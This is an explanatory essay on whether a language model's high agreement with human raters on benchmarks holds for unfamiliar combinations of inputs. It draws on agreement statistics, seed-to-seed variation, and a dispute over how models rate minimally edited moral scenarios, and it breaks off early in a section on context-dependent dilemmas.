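# Does a model's agreement with human raters on a benchmark carry over to unfamiliar combinations of inputs?

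## What agreement with raters measures, and why it can hide a difference

Benchmark agreement is how closely a model's judgements match those of human raters on a fixed set of test items. Researchers rely on it when they want a model to stand in for people, whether to grade summaries and essays, predict how participants in an experiment will answer, or score another model's outputs during training. They usually collect human ratings for hundreds or thousands of items, run the model on the same items and compute a single measure of agreement. If agreement is high, they use the model on items that nobody has rated. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) starts from one such measure, a correlation of .95 between the moral ratings of people and those of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model.

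A benchmark includes only some of the ways familiar things can be combined, so agreement with raters on its items does not by itself show agreement on unrated ones. An unfamiliar combination is an input whose parts are each common but rarely or never occur together in the model's training data or in the benchmark. People and a model may judge in different ways yet agree on every item tested so far, and disagree only on an unfamiliar combination. Until someone tests such a combination, the difference is a hidden divergence, meaning that it is real but has produced no visible disagreement.

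### From ratings to a score

Most benchmarks begin with a panel of raters. SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, had two panels, one of three experts and one of five crowdworkers. Each rater scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, notes that the crowdworkers answered once and anonymously, while the experts went through two rounds and could see one another's first scores in the second. Averaging a panel's scores gives the model's target for each quality of each summary.

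Averaging raters' scores discards the human distribution, which is the spread of ratings that people give an item. A summary that five people all rate 3 gets the same average as one rated 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. The average therefore hides rater disagreement, which may come from error, an unclear item or real differences of view. SummEval is unusual in keeping the separate ratings available.

Four measures of agreement are common in this field. Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects that share for chance. It equals (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters answered at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Pearson correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the relationship between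 two sets of ratings fits a straight line. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's rating and the human one, in points on the scale.

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart-rate traces as normal or abnormal. Both call the same 6 abnormal and the same 11 normal, so they agree on 17 of 20, or 85%. One obstetrician calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%. At those rates, the expected agreement by chance would be 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.69.

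When one answer is rare, percentage agreement can be high while kappa is close to zero. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters reached 97% agreement on one item, but kappa (in the version for more than two raters) was 0.027. Nearly all the answers were the same, so chance would have produced almost as much agreement. Vanbelle and colleagues add that when positive findings are rare, agreement on the negative ones dominates the overall percentage, which matters for unusual items. They recommend computing agreement separately for each answer.

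Correlation can miss a difference in how extreme the ratings are. Suppose people's average ratings of four acts, on a scale from −4 (very wrong) to 4 (very right), are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a model's ratings are −4, −2, 2 and 4. The correlation is exactly 1 because each of the model's ratings is twice the human one. Yet every model rating is too extreme, and the mean absolute error is 1.5 points. Percent agreement is also perfect if the researcher records only whether each rating is above or below zero. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) advises against using correlation in place of agreement measures for this reason.

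The same problem arises when validating an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares texts in place of human raters. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the example of a judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low, and so has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. Scoring everything too low by the same amount doesn't affect how systems are ranked, but it can change who passes an exam. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore reports correlation, absolute error and a kappa for the pass/fail line.

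Careful reporting of this kind still describes only the items in the benchmark, in the proportions in which they happen to occur there.

### Two rules that agree on 95 items in 100

Take raters who call an act wrong if it harms someone, and a model that calls it wrong if the word "steals" appears in the description. In most ordinary descriptions the two cues go together. A benchmark of 100 items might look like this:

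| Description | Raters | Model | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, with the word ("A man steals a pensioner's rent money") | wrong | wrong | 50 |
| No harm, without the word ("A man waters his neighbour's plants") | not wrong | not wrong | 45 |
| Harm, without the word ("A man tricks a pensioner out of her savings") | wrong | not wrong | 3 |
| No harm, with the word ("A woman steals a glance at the clock") | not wrong | wrong | 2 |

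Agreement is 95%, and kappa is high at 0.90. If all four rows were equally common, agreement would fall to 50% and kappa to 0, which is chance level. On the last two rows alone, agreement is 0%. These figures differ only because the mix of items changes, while the model and raters stay the same. The 95% correctly measured how often harm and the word "steals" coincide in one collection of sentences, but it gave very little information about which of the two the model was tracking.

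The arithmetic generalises. Let a be the overall agreement and e the share of the benchmark that some type of item makes up. The disagreements amount to 1 − a of all items. In the worst case every one of them falls within that type, where the rate of disagreement is then (1 − a)/e. Agreement on the type is guaranteed only to be at least

max(0, 1 − (1 − a)/e).

When a is 95%, a type that makes up 10% of the benchmark is guaranteed at least 1 − 0.05/0.10 = 50% agreement. For a type that makes up 5%, such as the mismatched sentences in the table, the guaranteed minimum is 1 − 0.05/0.05 = 0. To guarantee 90% agreement on a type that small, the model needs 99.5% agreement overall. If the benchmark lacks a combination altogether, e is zero, and even a perfect overall score doesn't guarantee any agreement on that combination.

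This bound is the simplest case of a measure defined in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024), which is the worst average loss over all subpopulations above a chosen size. When each answer is either right or wrong and a subpopulation can be any set of items, the measure reduces to (1 − a)/e, capped at 1. The paper calls this the most conservative reading. An analyst who considers only groups defined by a few meaningful attributes gets a milder worst case and can estimate it from data. The choice of attributes matters, because checking one at a time can miss a failure in a combination of them. In the paper's example, a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, errors differed significantly between groups once the groups were defined by age and race together instead of by either alone.

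Real systems seldom score as low on one type of input as the bound allows. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reports the accuracy of several fake-news detectors by topic. One averages 88.65%, with 97.37% on military stories and 75.00% on science. Two others have nearly equal averages, 91.58% and 91.63%, but score 86.96% and 89.66% on their weakest topics. These gaps are sizeable, but even the lowest score is far from zero. The bound gives the range of scores on one type of input that an overall score permits, and only a test on that type can show where in the range a model falls.

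### Equally good training runs that behave differently

In practice, training favors harm over the word less strongly than one might expect, given that a model that tracked harm would match the raters on all 100 sentences. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why models rely on a cue that coincides with the right answer, such as the background of a photograph, even in tasks that are easy to learn without it. For simple linear classifiers, the paper traces this reliance to two skews that the coincidence puts into the training data, one geometric and one statistical. If harm and the word coincide in every training and test item, the data give no reason to prefer either.

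D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Which model it returns depends on seemingly arbitrary choices.

The smallest example D'Amour and colleagues give is a model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.3 a day if β is 0.5 and D is 5, but also if β is 0.4 and D is 10, so early case counts cannot distinguish the two pairs, however many counts there are. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data from a simulated outbreak,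 parameter settings that matched the data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

Nobody can write down the equivalent solutions for a large neural network, so the same researchers retrained models while changing only the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary details such as starting values and the order of examples. In one test, they compared models with human raters at scoring how similar two sentences are in meaning. They trained the language model BERT five times from scratch and then fine-tuned each version 20 times on human similarity scores. The resulting models' correlations with the human scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.90, close enough that a developer would treat the models as interchangeable.

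The team then gave the models sentences such as "a doctor is walking" and measured whether each model scored them as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking". They compared these results for each profession with the share of women who hold the job in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, so some relied on gender stereotypes far more than others. The rank correlation between a model's agreement with raters on the ordinary test and its reliance on stereotypes was only 0.21, so picking the model that best matched the raters would have revealed little about this difference.

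BERT is small and old by present standards, but recent evidence suggests that scale only partly solves the problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recogniser containing a two-billion-parameter language model on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, using six random seeds. On held-out audiobooks, the six versions differed by 0.04 percentage points in word error rate. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they differed by 8.57 points, and the version that did best on the audiobooks did worst. With a language model four times the size, the differences over three seeds were 0.06 and 2.66 points. A larger and more varied set of training speech reduced the seed's influence on the gaps between demographic groups but did not remove it. Transcription has a correct answer, which moral or aesthetic judgement may not,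 but the mechanism is the one that D'Amour and colleagues described.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word predictions of models that differed only in their random seed. Predictions for frequent words converged faster and more reliably than those for infrequent ones. After the models diverged, larger ones converged again faster late in training, while the smaller ones never did. These results fit the idea that training constrains a model's predictions more where examples are plentiful. They are suggestive evidence at most about unfamiliar combinations of inputs, because a rare word is different from a rare combination of common words.

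Retraining a model with new seeds will not expose every hidden difference from human raters. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from faults that any model would have if it fit the data well. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. Because the ink predicted the diagnosis in that data, every retrained copy would learn to use it, agree with the other copies, and fail on unmarked skin. Agreement between copies of a model is therefore weak evidence that any of them makes judgments the way people do.

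### What kind of new item

"New" covers several situations, and benchmark agreement supports very different conclusions in each.

If the new items come from the same source as the benchmark, ordinary sampling theory applies. If a model agrees with raters on 95 of 100 randomly chosen sentences, we can estimate that it will agree with them on 95% of further sentences from that source, give or take about four points. Benchmarks are good for this kind of estimate, and the two-cue example does not contradict it.

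That guarantee does not cover new combinations of known parts. The model has seen every word in "A woman steals a glance" thousands of times, but if the source almost never produces such sentences, the sample carries almost no information about them. The model should get them right if it works out the meaning of the whole from the parts, an ability called compositional generalisation, but it may not if it responds to the nearest familiar wording.

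In a wholly new domain, the individual parts of an input are unfamiliar too, as when a model that matched people's judgments of everyday misdeeds has to judge disputes over maritime salvage. Researchers call both new domains and new combinations out-of-distribution, meaning that the inputs come from a different mix than the one on which developers trained or validated the model. A user can usually see that a domain is new and may think to check the model's answers, but a new combination is harder to notice because each word in it looks ordinary.

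Schröder and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect models to have trouble with unfamiliar combinations. A language model learns from text as sequences of tokens (words or fragments of words). They argue that good performance should therefore extend to similar sequences, but that nothing ensures it extends to similar meanings. They acknowledge that developers now also train models to follow instructions and satisfy human raters, but hold that their argument still applies because the input is still tokens. The argument shows that there is no guarantee, but not that a given model fails, since a network that learns from tokens may still come to represent something close to meaning. Experiments are needed to find out how often that happens.

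A better score on familiar items also doesn't reliably mean a better score on shifted items. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases where models that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data. It found these on the medical-image collection Camelyon17 and, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. In such cases, a developer who always keeps the model with the best score on familiar data would be selecting for worse performance on shifted data.

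Researchers therefore use stress tests, which D'Amour and colleagues sort by method. The first method splits an existing test set into groups and scores each one, which works only for types of input that the set already contains. The second uses data from a different source. For example, ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease, identical except for the random seed, varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training than on the standard test set. Two copies whose confidence was equally well calibrated on the familiar cameras differed in calibration on the new one. The third method changes one thing in an item and compares the answers before and after. It suits unfamiliar combinations particularly well because it can change the relevant cue while keeping most of the wording the same.

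### Reliability and the noise ceiling

Low agreement on an unusual item may be due to the raters. If a second panel would have given quite different averages, no model could have matched the first panel's averages closely.

Reliability measures this consistency. Let R_1 be the correlation, across items, between the ratings of one rater and those of another. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate panels of k raters each:

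R_k = kR_1/(1 + (k − 1)R_1).

With R_1 = 0.5 and five raters, R_k is 2.5/3, or 0.83. The noise ceiling, the highest correlation that any predictor could be expected to reach with the panel's average, is the square root of R_k, here 0.91. It is higher than R_k because a second panel's average would contain noise and a perfect predictor would not. Narayanan finds similar values for the coherence ratings of SummEval's five crowdworkers, with an R_1 of 0.49, an R_k of 0.83 and a ceiling of 0.91. One of those crowdworkers correlates at only 0.63 with the average of the other four. A model that correlates at 0.8 with such a panel would predict the average better than a typical member does, but would still leave some variation that isn't noise unexplained.

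A high ceiling shows that the panel's ratings are consistent but not that they are valid, because its members may have consistently rated a quality other than the one the researcher had in mind.

Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the ceiling without assuming that every item is equally noisy. Average ratings vary because the items differ and because each average contains noise. The variance of this noise is the variance among the item's raters divided by the number of raters. The ceiling is the square root of the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives a formula of the same form. The ceiling therefore drops when raters disagree more or when the items are more alike, because noise then makes up a larger share of the variance.

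For this reason, a ceiling computed on a whole benchmark does not carry over to unusual subsets of it. Cumlin used 2,500 speech clips, each rated for sound quality by five people, to compare an automatic quality model's correlation with the average ratings against the ceiling, both on the full set and on parts of it. The last column below gives the model's correlation divided by the ceiling, which estimates how the model would correlate with noise-free averages.

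| Clips | Model's correlation | Ceiling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 0.92 |
| Bandpass-filtered | 0.934 | 0.969 | 0.96 |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 0.76 |
| Bursts of distortion | 0.392 | 0.701 | 0.56 |

The raw correlation is very poor on clips with bursts of distortion, partly because the ratings are noisy. After the correction, the model still does much worse on these clips than on others. Without the ceiling, a reader could not tell how much of the poor correlation comes from noisy ratings and how much from the model.

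Unusual items are especially prone to this problem because they can confuse people as well as models. Raters share conventions and precedents for judging ordinary acts, but they may read a sentence about a strange act in different ways, suspect a joke or a misprint, or have no view. In the experiment by Schröder and colleagues, a man who "blocked his wife from leaving home or interacting with others" received an average moral rating of −3, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1.65. When the wording changed to "leaving earth or interacting with aliens", the average moved to −0.06 and the standard deviation rose to 2.47. With a spread that wide, many of the raters must have held definite opinions in opposite directions, even though an average so close to zero looks like indifference.

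More raters can fix part of this. If R_1 falls from 0.5 on ordinary items to 0.2 on odd ones, the ceiling for five raters drops from 0.91 to 0.75, and it takes twenty raters to bring it back to 0.91. The extra fifteen raters make the average more precise, but they don't resolve any disagreement. If people are divided over the aliens, a model that matches the average exactly will have matched a judgement that hardly any of them made.

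## Moral scenarios with a few words changed

To test whether a language model's moral judgements match people's, researchers usually give it short descriptions of good and bad acts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that evaluations of ethical competence mainly check whether a model matches human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios. Researchers have since disputed what happens to one such match, the correlation of .95 mentioned at the start, when someone edits the scenarios.

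### The original result

In 2023 Dillion, Tandon and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with human raters on 464 scenarios from five earlier psychology papers (*Can AI language models replace human participants?*). The acts ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. The team first showed the model 16 other scenarios with their human ratings as examples, then asked it to rate the 464. The model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at .95, and in the one dataset that allowed a breakdown by age and gender, the correlation stayed above .93 in every group. The team also checked whether the model had memorised the scenarios and concluded that it had not.

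Dillion and colleagues called this finding "just one anecdote" and did not recommend replacing human participants. They suggested that moral judgement might be unusually easy to predict because people's ratings depend heavily on a few features of a scenario, such as whether the act was intentional, whether it did damage and whether the victim was vulnerable. A language model may detect these features easily. GPT-3.5 did worse where considerations conflicted. For instance, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

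A team led by Matthew Grizzard then compared ratings from two models, the same version of GPT-3.5 and the later GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The correlations were again high, but in 52 of the 60 situations the model's rating clearly differed from the human average. The models exaggerated in a way that correlation doesn't detect, rating good and neutral acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse.

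The models also reused the same few scores. Across the 60 situations, one model gave only 9 different scores and the other gave 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because averaging hundreds of people's whole-number ratings will produce many different decimals even if each person uses only a few scores. But giving identical scores to acts that people rated very differently is still a failure, and it matters to a psychologist who wants to know which of two bad acts people consider worse.

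All of this concerns ordinary scenarios. Grizzard's team showed that the agreement was less close than the figure of .95 suggests, but did not show that it would fail on new combinations.

### Thirty edited sentences

Schröder and colleagues tested that directly. They rewrote 30 of the 464 scenarios in a common format beginning "Person X", then made a second version of each that kept most of the words but changed the meaning. The smallest edit replaced one letter, so that Person X cut the beard off a local elder "to shave him" instead of "to shame him".

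They recruited 400 people in the United States, of whom 374 passed an attention check, and randomly assigned each person to rate either the original or the edited sentences from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). In the instructions, they warned raters that some behaviours might seem bizarre, told them that the surprising words were not errors, and asked them to assume that the act had really happened.

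Four models received the same instructions, along with some rated examples. They were GPT-3.5-Turbo (a later version than the one in the 2023 paper) and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Llama-3.1 70B from Meta, and Centaur, a version of that Llama model further trained on people's responses in psychology experiments. The team ran each query ten times and averaged the answers.

| Rater | Correlation with people, original sentences | Correlation with people, edited sentences | Average change in rating after the edit |
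|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |

All four correlations fell significantly. People changed their ratings by 2.20 points on average, about five times as much as GPT-4o-mini and nearly twice as much as Centaur. Centaur did about as well as the Llama model its developers built it from, so its extra training on psychology experiments made almost no difference here.

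The correlations on the original sentences are less impressive than they look, because a model can reach .99 on these 30 sentences just by telling clearly good acts from clearly bad ones. People's average ratings lie between 2.40 and 3.40 for the 16 good acts and between −3.49 and −1.96 for the 14 bad acts, so a rule that gave every good act one score and every bad act another would correlate at .99 with the human averages. The edited sentences are harder because their averages run from −1.87 to 3.01, and many are close to zero.

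People's ratings of the original sentences correlate at .54 with other people's ratings of the edited versions, which provides a baseline for the models. Ignoring the edits and reusing the human ratings of the originals would have predicted the new ratings about as well as GPT-4o-mini did (.53) and better than GPT-3.5-Turbo did (.46). Llama and Centaur did a little better than this baseline.

Three of the items show what happened in more detail.

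| Original wording | Edit | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him" | "to shave him" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Worked on a campaign to release "wrongfully convicted prisoners" | "rightfully convicted prisoners" | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Set traps to kill "stray cats" | "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

The beard edit turns a humiliation into a mildly odd description of a shave. People's average rating rises from strongly negative to just above neutral, but GPT-4o-mini's rating hardly moves. The edited sentence about prisoners uses only ordinary words and its meaning is plain, but people rarely campaign to release those who belong in prison, so it is a good example of an unfamiliar combination. The model's rating of this sentence differs from people's by more than five points on a scale that spans only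 eight points.

GPT-4o-mini did respond to the edit in the rats scenario. Its rating rose by 2.37 points, more than on any other item, but it still rated the act as wrong, while people on average considered it fairly acceptable. The average human rating changed sign on eight of the 30 items, and GPT-4o-mini's rating never did. The model's rating changed by less than half a point on 23 items. The human average changed that little on only one, in which a driver goes one second, instead of an hour, out of his way to pick up a friend.

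Schröder and colleagues take these results as support for their argument that models generalise according to similar wording, not similar meaning. The GPT-4o-mini results fit this argument well, as its ratings of the original and edited sentences correlate at .99. The evidence is weaker for Llama and Centaur, whose correlations of .80 and .83 don't differ significantly from the human figure of .54 once the researchers correct for multiple tests. They therefore also predicted the ratings of the edited sentences from those of the originals, comparing one regression line for people and model together with a separate line for each. Separate lines fitted significantly better for both Llama (p = .007) and Centaur (p = .003), so these two models responded to the edits, but differently from people.

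This difference between models also limits the theoretical claim. All four received the same sentences with the same small edits, yet Llama's ratings changed nearly three times as much as GPT-4o-mini's. How a model rates two sentences therefore depends on what it learned in training as well as on how much their wording overlaps.

Some ratings may also have stayed the same because the model took the changed words for typos. Someone who reads that a man cut off an elder's beard "to shave him" might assume "shave" is a misprint, correct it and rate the original act. A model trained to work around people's typing errors might do the same. The instructions tried to prevent this by saying that the strange words were intended, but the model may have given this little weight. If so, it would have understood the edited sentence but rated the original. That would be just as bad for a researcher who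 wants to use the ratings, but better instructions might fix it.

### The reply: confusing sentences make poor tests

The lead author of the 2023 paper responded in June 2026 with *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Dillion, Liu and colleagues argue that many of the edited sentences made too little sense for people to have stable views about them. Their examples include "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten" and a sentence in which someone closes the elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in. They argue that if raters don't know what to make of a sentence, a mismatch between a model and the average rating is hard to interpret.

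They then built their own test from 72 of the original scenarios and 72 new versions. The new versions also changed the moral meaning, but by varying four things known to affect moral judgement: how much an act helps, how much it harms, how vulnerable the person affected is, and whether the act is intentional. A sample of 727 people, representative of the United States by age, gender and ethnicity, rated the scenarios for morality and for how confusing they were. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which Schröder and colleagues had also tested, along with GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

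| Model | Correlation, original | Correlation, new | Mean squared error, original | Mean squared error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | .97 | .89 | 1.56 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .97 | .94 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5 | .98 | .95 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Qwen-3-32B | .97 | .95 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between the model's ratings and people's, so it gives large misses extra weight and also rises when the model's ratings are exaggerated. Every model did slightly worse on the new scenarios by both measures. But when Dillion and colleagues averaged the absolute errors of all four models, the error was only 0.08 points higher on the new scenarios than on the originals. This difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.20).

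The two models tested in both studies provide the most informative comparison. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings correlated with people's at .46 on the sentences that Schröder and colleagues edited, but at .89 on the other study's new scenarios. For GPT-4o-mini, the correlations were .53 and .94. The new scenarios were unlikely to be in either model's training data, so neither model needs to have seen a scenario before to match people on it. This is evidence against any broad claim that agreement disappears whenever the wording is new. Better models can't be the main reason the two papers' results differ, because the older models also did well on the new scenarios.

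Dillion and colleagues attribute the difference to confusion. They also had people rate the 60 sentences from the earlier study. On average, people rated the edited sentences 2.70 for confusion, compared with 1.45 for the originals and 1.58 for the new scenarios in the reply. People also disagreed more about the edited sentences, with an average standard deviation of 1.66, compared with 1.30 for the originals and 1.37 for the new scenarios. Across all the sentences, the models made larger errors where people were more confused and where they disagreed more.

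To find out how much of the models' trouble this might explain, the team compared the models' errors on the original and edited versions of the 30 pairs from Schröder and colleagues. The error was on average 1.08 points larger on the edited version. They then used regression to estimate this gap for an edit that caused no extra confusion. The estimate was 0.63 points and still significant (p = .032). When they also accounted for how much each edit had increased disagreement among raters, the estimated gap fell to 0.44 points and was no longer significant (p = .18). They concluded that the models' poor results on these sentences were probably due largely to unstable human judgements.

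The paper also bears on the complaint from Grizzard's team that models exaggerate. Dillion and colleagues report that GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen had no significant tendency to rate scenarios higher or lower than people did. But this test averages signed errors, so a model that rates good acts too high and bad acts too low would pass because its errors cancel out. The squared errors are more informative. On the new scenarios, GPT-5 and Qwen both correlate at .95 with people, yet GPT-5's squared error is nearly twice as large as Qwen's.

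### Unclear or only unfamiliar?

People often find unfamiliar combinations harder to understand, so a researcher who removes every confusing sentence from a test will also remove some unfamiliar ones, perhaps including those on which the model fails. But a sentence that nobody understands cannot test whether a model judges as people do. The dispute depends on whether the edited sentences were unclear or only unfamiliar, which readers can partly check using the published ratings.

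Dillion and colleagues adjust for disagreement among raters partly because it makes the average rating less precise, but the loss of precision in the original experiment was small. If the 374 raters divided evenly, about 187 people rated each version of a sentence. With a typical standard deviation of 2.2, chance would shift the average rating of an edited sentence by about 0.16 points. GPT-4o-mini missed those averages by 2.78 points on average, compared with 0.89 for the original sentences. The noise ceiling for the edited sentences is about .99, far above any of the models' correlations.

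The strangest sentences also don't account for most of GPT-4o-mini's errors. Its largest error was on the campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners (5.16 points), and the next largest was on someone who "ran on the course during the marathon in order to win" (5.12), which describes running a race. It rated that act −3.90, about the same as taking a shortcut. It also gave 3.74 to finding an expensive briefcase and trying to locate its key, which people rated slightly below neutral, presumably because they suspected theft. Its error on the tree and the injured kitten was 2.81, almost exactly the average.

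GPT-4o-mini's error remains high without the ten edits that read most strangely: the aliens, the mosquito, the laid-off enemy squad, the extension to a city, the pizza on a corpse, the pony lashed with a blade of grass, the children left for two seconds, the painted dog, the rescued tree and the leg shaved in sympathy with a cancer patient. Its average error is 2.95 points on those ten and 2.69 on the other twenty, compared with 0.85 on the original versions of those twenty. Another reader might choose a different ten, and the reply does not list confusion ratings for individual sentences, which would have made the choice less arbitrary. But the two groups differ so little that strangeness is unlikely to be the main cause of this model's failure.

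Disagreement among raters is more strongly related to the errors. For seven of the edited sentences, the human ratings had a standard deviation below 2. GPT-4o-mini's average error was 1.73 points on these and 3.10 on the other 23, which supports the observation that models do worse where people disagree. But even on those seven, the error was nearly three times as large as on the originals (0.63). The model put all seven on the correct side of neutral but rated them too extremely. For example, it rated shaking a baby doll until it broke at −3.46, while people rated it at −1.62.

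The adjustment for disagreement is the weakest step in the reply, because it can hide real errors by the model. On a scale from −4 to +4, ratings can't spread far if their average is 3.4, but they can if it is near zero. An edit that turns a clearly good or clearly bad act into a debatable one therefore tends to both move the average towards the middle and increase the spread. A model that ignores the edit will keep its extreme rating and make a large error on those sentences. The regression will then attribute part of the error to the increased spread, although the model made it by missing the change in meaning.

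For example, among the edited sentences, people's ratings varied most for the one about the prisoners, with a standard deviation of 2.93. Probably few people misunderstood it, though some may have misread "rightfully". They more likely disagreed about mercy, punishment or prisons. Treating this disagreement as a fault in the test would excuse the model for giving the campaign almost the highest possible rating. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that variability reflects genuine disagreement as well as noise, and that their result does not rule out models doing worse because the items are harder.

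The final estimate of the gap, 0.44, is also very imprecise. With only 30 pairs and two related explanations, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no remaining gap and with one as large as the gap before any adjustment. The estimate also relies on relatively few pairs, because it describes edits that add no confusion, which were uncommon in the set. Adjusting for confusion alone, which left a significant gap of 0.63 points, is easier to defend. It suggests that confusion might account for roughly two fifths of the original gap, and even this may be too high if the edits that confused people most were also the ones that changed the meaning most.

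The models answered the same question about confusion on a scale from 1 (perfectly clear) to 7 (extremely confusing). If the human raters used that scale too, their average of 2.70 means that they found most of the edited sentences fairly clear, though less clear than ordinary ones.

The 72 new scenarios also have limits as a test of the claim about wording and meaning. They vary harm, help, vulnerability and intention, which are close to the features that the 2023 paper had suggested models might find easy to detect. Schröder and colleagues set a harder test by often keeping the words that usually signal a good or bad act while removing what made it good or bad. The edited sentence about the marathon, for example, keeps "in order to win" but removes the shortcut. If a new scenario makes an act worse by adding a word that usually goes with worse acts, a model that relies on such words will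 give the right answer. The new scenarios therefore show that models can follow changes in moral meaning, but not whether they do so when familiar wording suggests the opposite judgment.

The reply does not report how far people's ratings moved between the original and new versions. If people rated most of the new versions much like the originals, even a model that ignored the changes would have scored well. If their ratings moved as far as they did in the earlier study, the models must have followed most of the changes to keep the extra error as low as 0.08 points. A direct test would correlate the change in the model's rating with the change in people's ratings across the pairs.

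### What newer models change

GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model in either study. Its results on the disputed sentences would be the best evidence on whether the problem is going away, but the reply does not report them separately in its tables or supplement. The 1.08-point gap is an average over four models, two of which had already done badly in the first study.

The ratings that Schröder and colleagues published imply a gap of 1.89 points for GPT-4o-mini. The pooled figure of 1.08 is much smaller, possibly because GPT-5 and Qwen handled the edits far better. If GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini both still had a gap of about 1.9 points, GPT-5 and Qwen would have to average only about 0.3 to produce that figure. But the new study also used different raters and a different prompt, without the rated examples or the warning about strange wording, so the older models may have improved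 too. On the new scenarios, where results are reported separately for each model, correlation rises modestly, from .89 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to .95 for GPT-5, and squared error falls more sharply, from 2.29 to 1.10.

Some indirect evidence suggests that GPT-5 detects odd combinations. Dillion and colleagues had the three GPT models predict how confusing people would find each of the 204 sentences in the two studies. The correlation with people's ratings was .31 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, .46 for GPT-4o-mini and .81 for GPT-5. A model that registered only the familiar words could hardly have reached .81, so it is less plausible that GPT-5 misses the edits. However, a model can detect that a sentence is strange and still mispredict how people will rate it morally.

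Predicting how people are divided is harder than predicting their average. Dillion and colleagues measured this with the earth mover's distance, the average number of scale points responses would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. The common method is to ask a model the same question many times and treat its answers as coming from different people. These answers hardly varied, and the average distance over all 144 scenarios and four models was therefore 1.22 points. Asking the model directly to estimate the average and standard deviation of people's ratings reduced the distance to 0.80.

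That method did noticeably worse on the new scenarios than on the originals. When the comparison included only scenarios for which every method gave a usable answer, the distance was 0.65 points for the originals and 0.91 for the new ones. The models estimated the average human rating almost as accurately on these clear, newly written scenarios as on the originals, but their estimates of the full range of opinion were about 40% less accurate.

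A user also could not have relied on the models' confidence to identify their mistakes. GPT-5 was less confident about scenarios on which people disagreed, but its confidence was unrelated to how far its rating was from the human average (r = −.02). GPT-4o-mini tended to be slightly more confident where its error was larger (r = .20).

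## Moral dilemmas with added circumstances or irrelevant detail

People often change their verdict on a moral dilemma when they learn more about it. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, give the example of a law-abiding person who would not smuggle an illegal medicine for a stranger but might do so for their own child. A model can match people's verdict about the stranger without matching the change. Some invented figures show the difference, each being the probability of breaking the rule:

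| | Stranger | Own child | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
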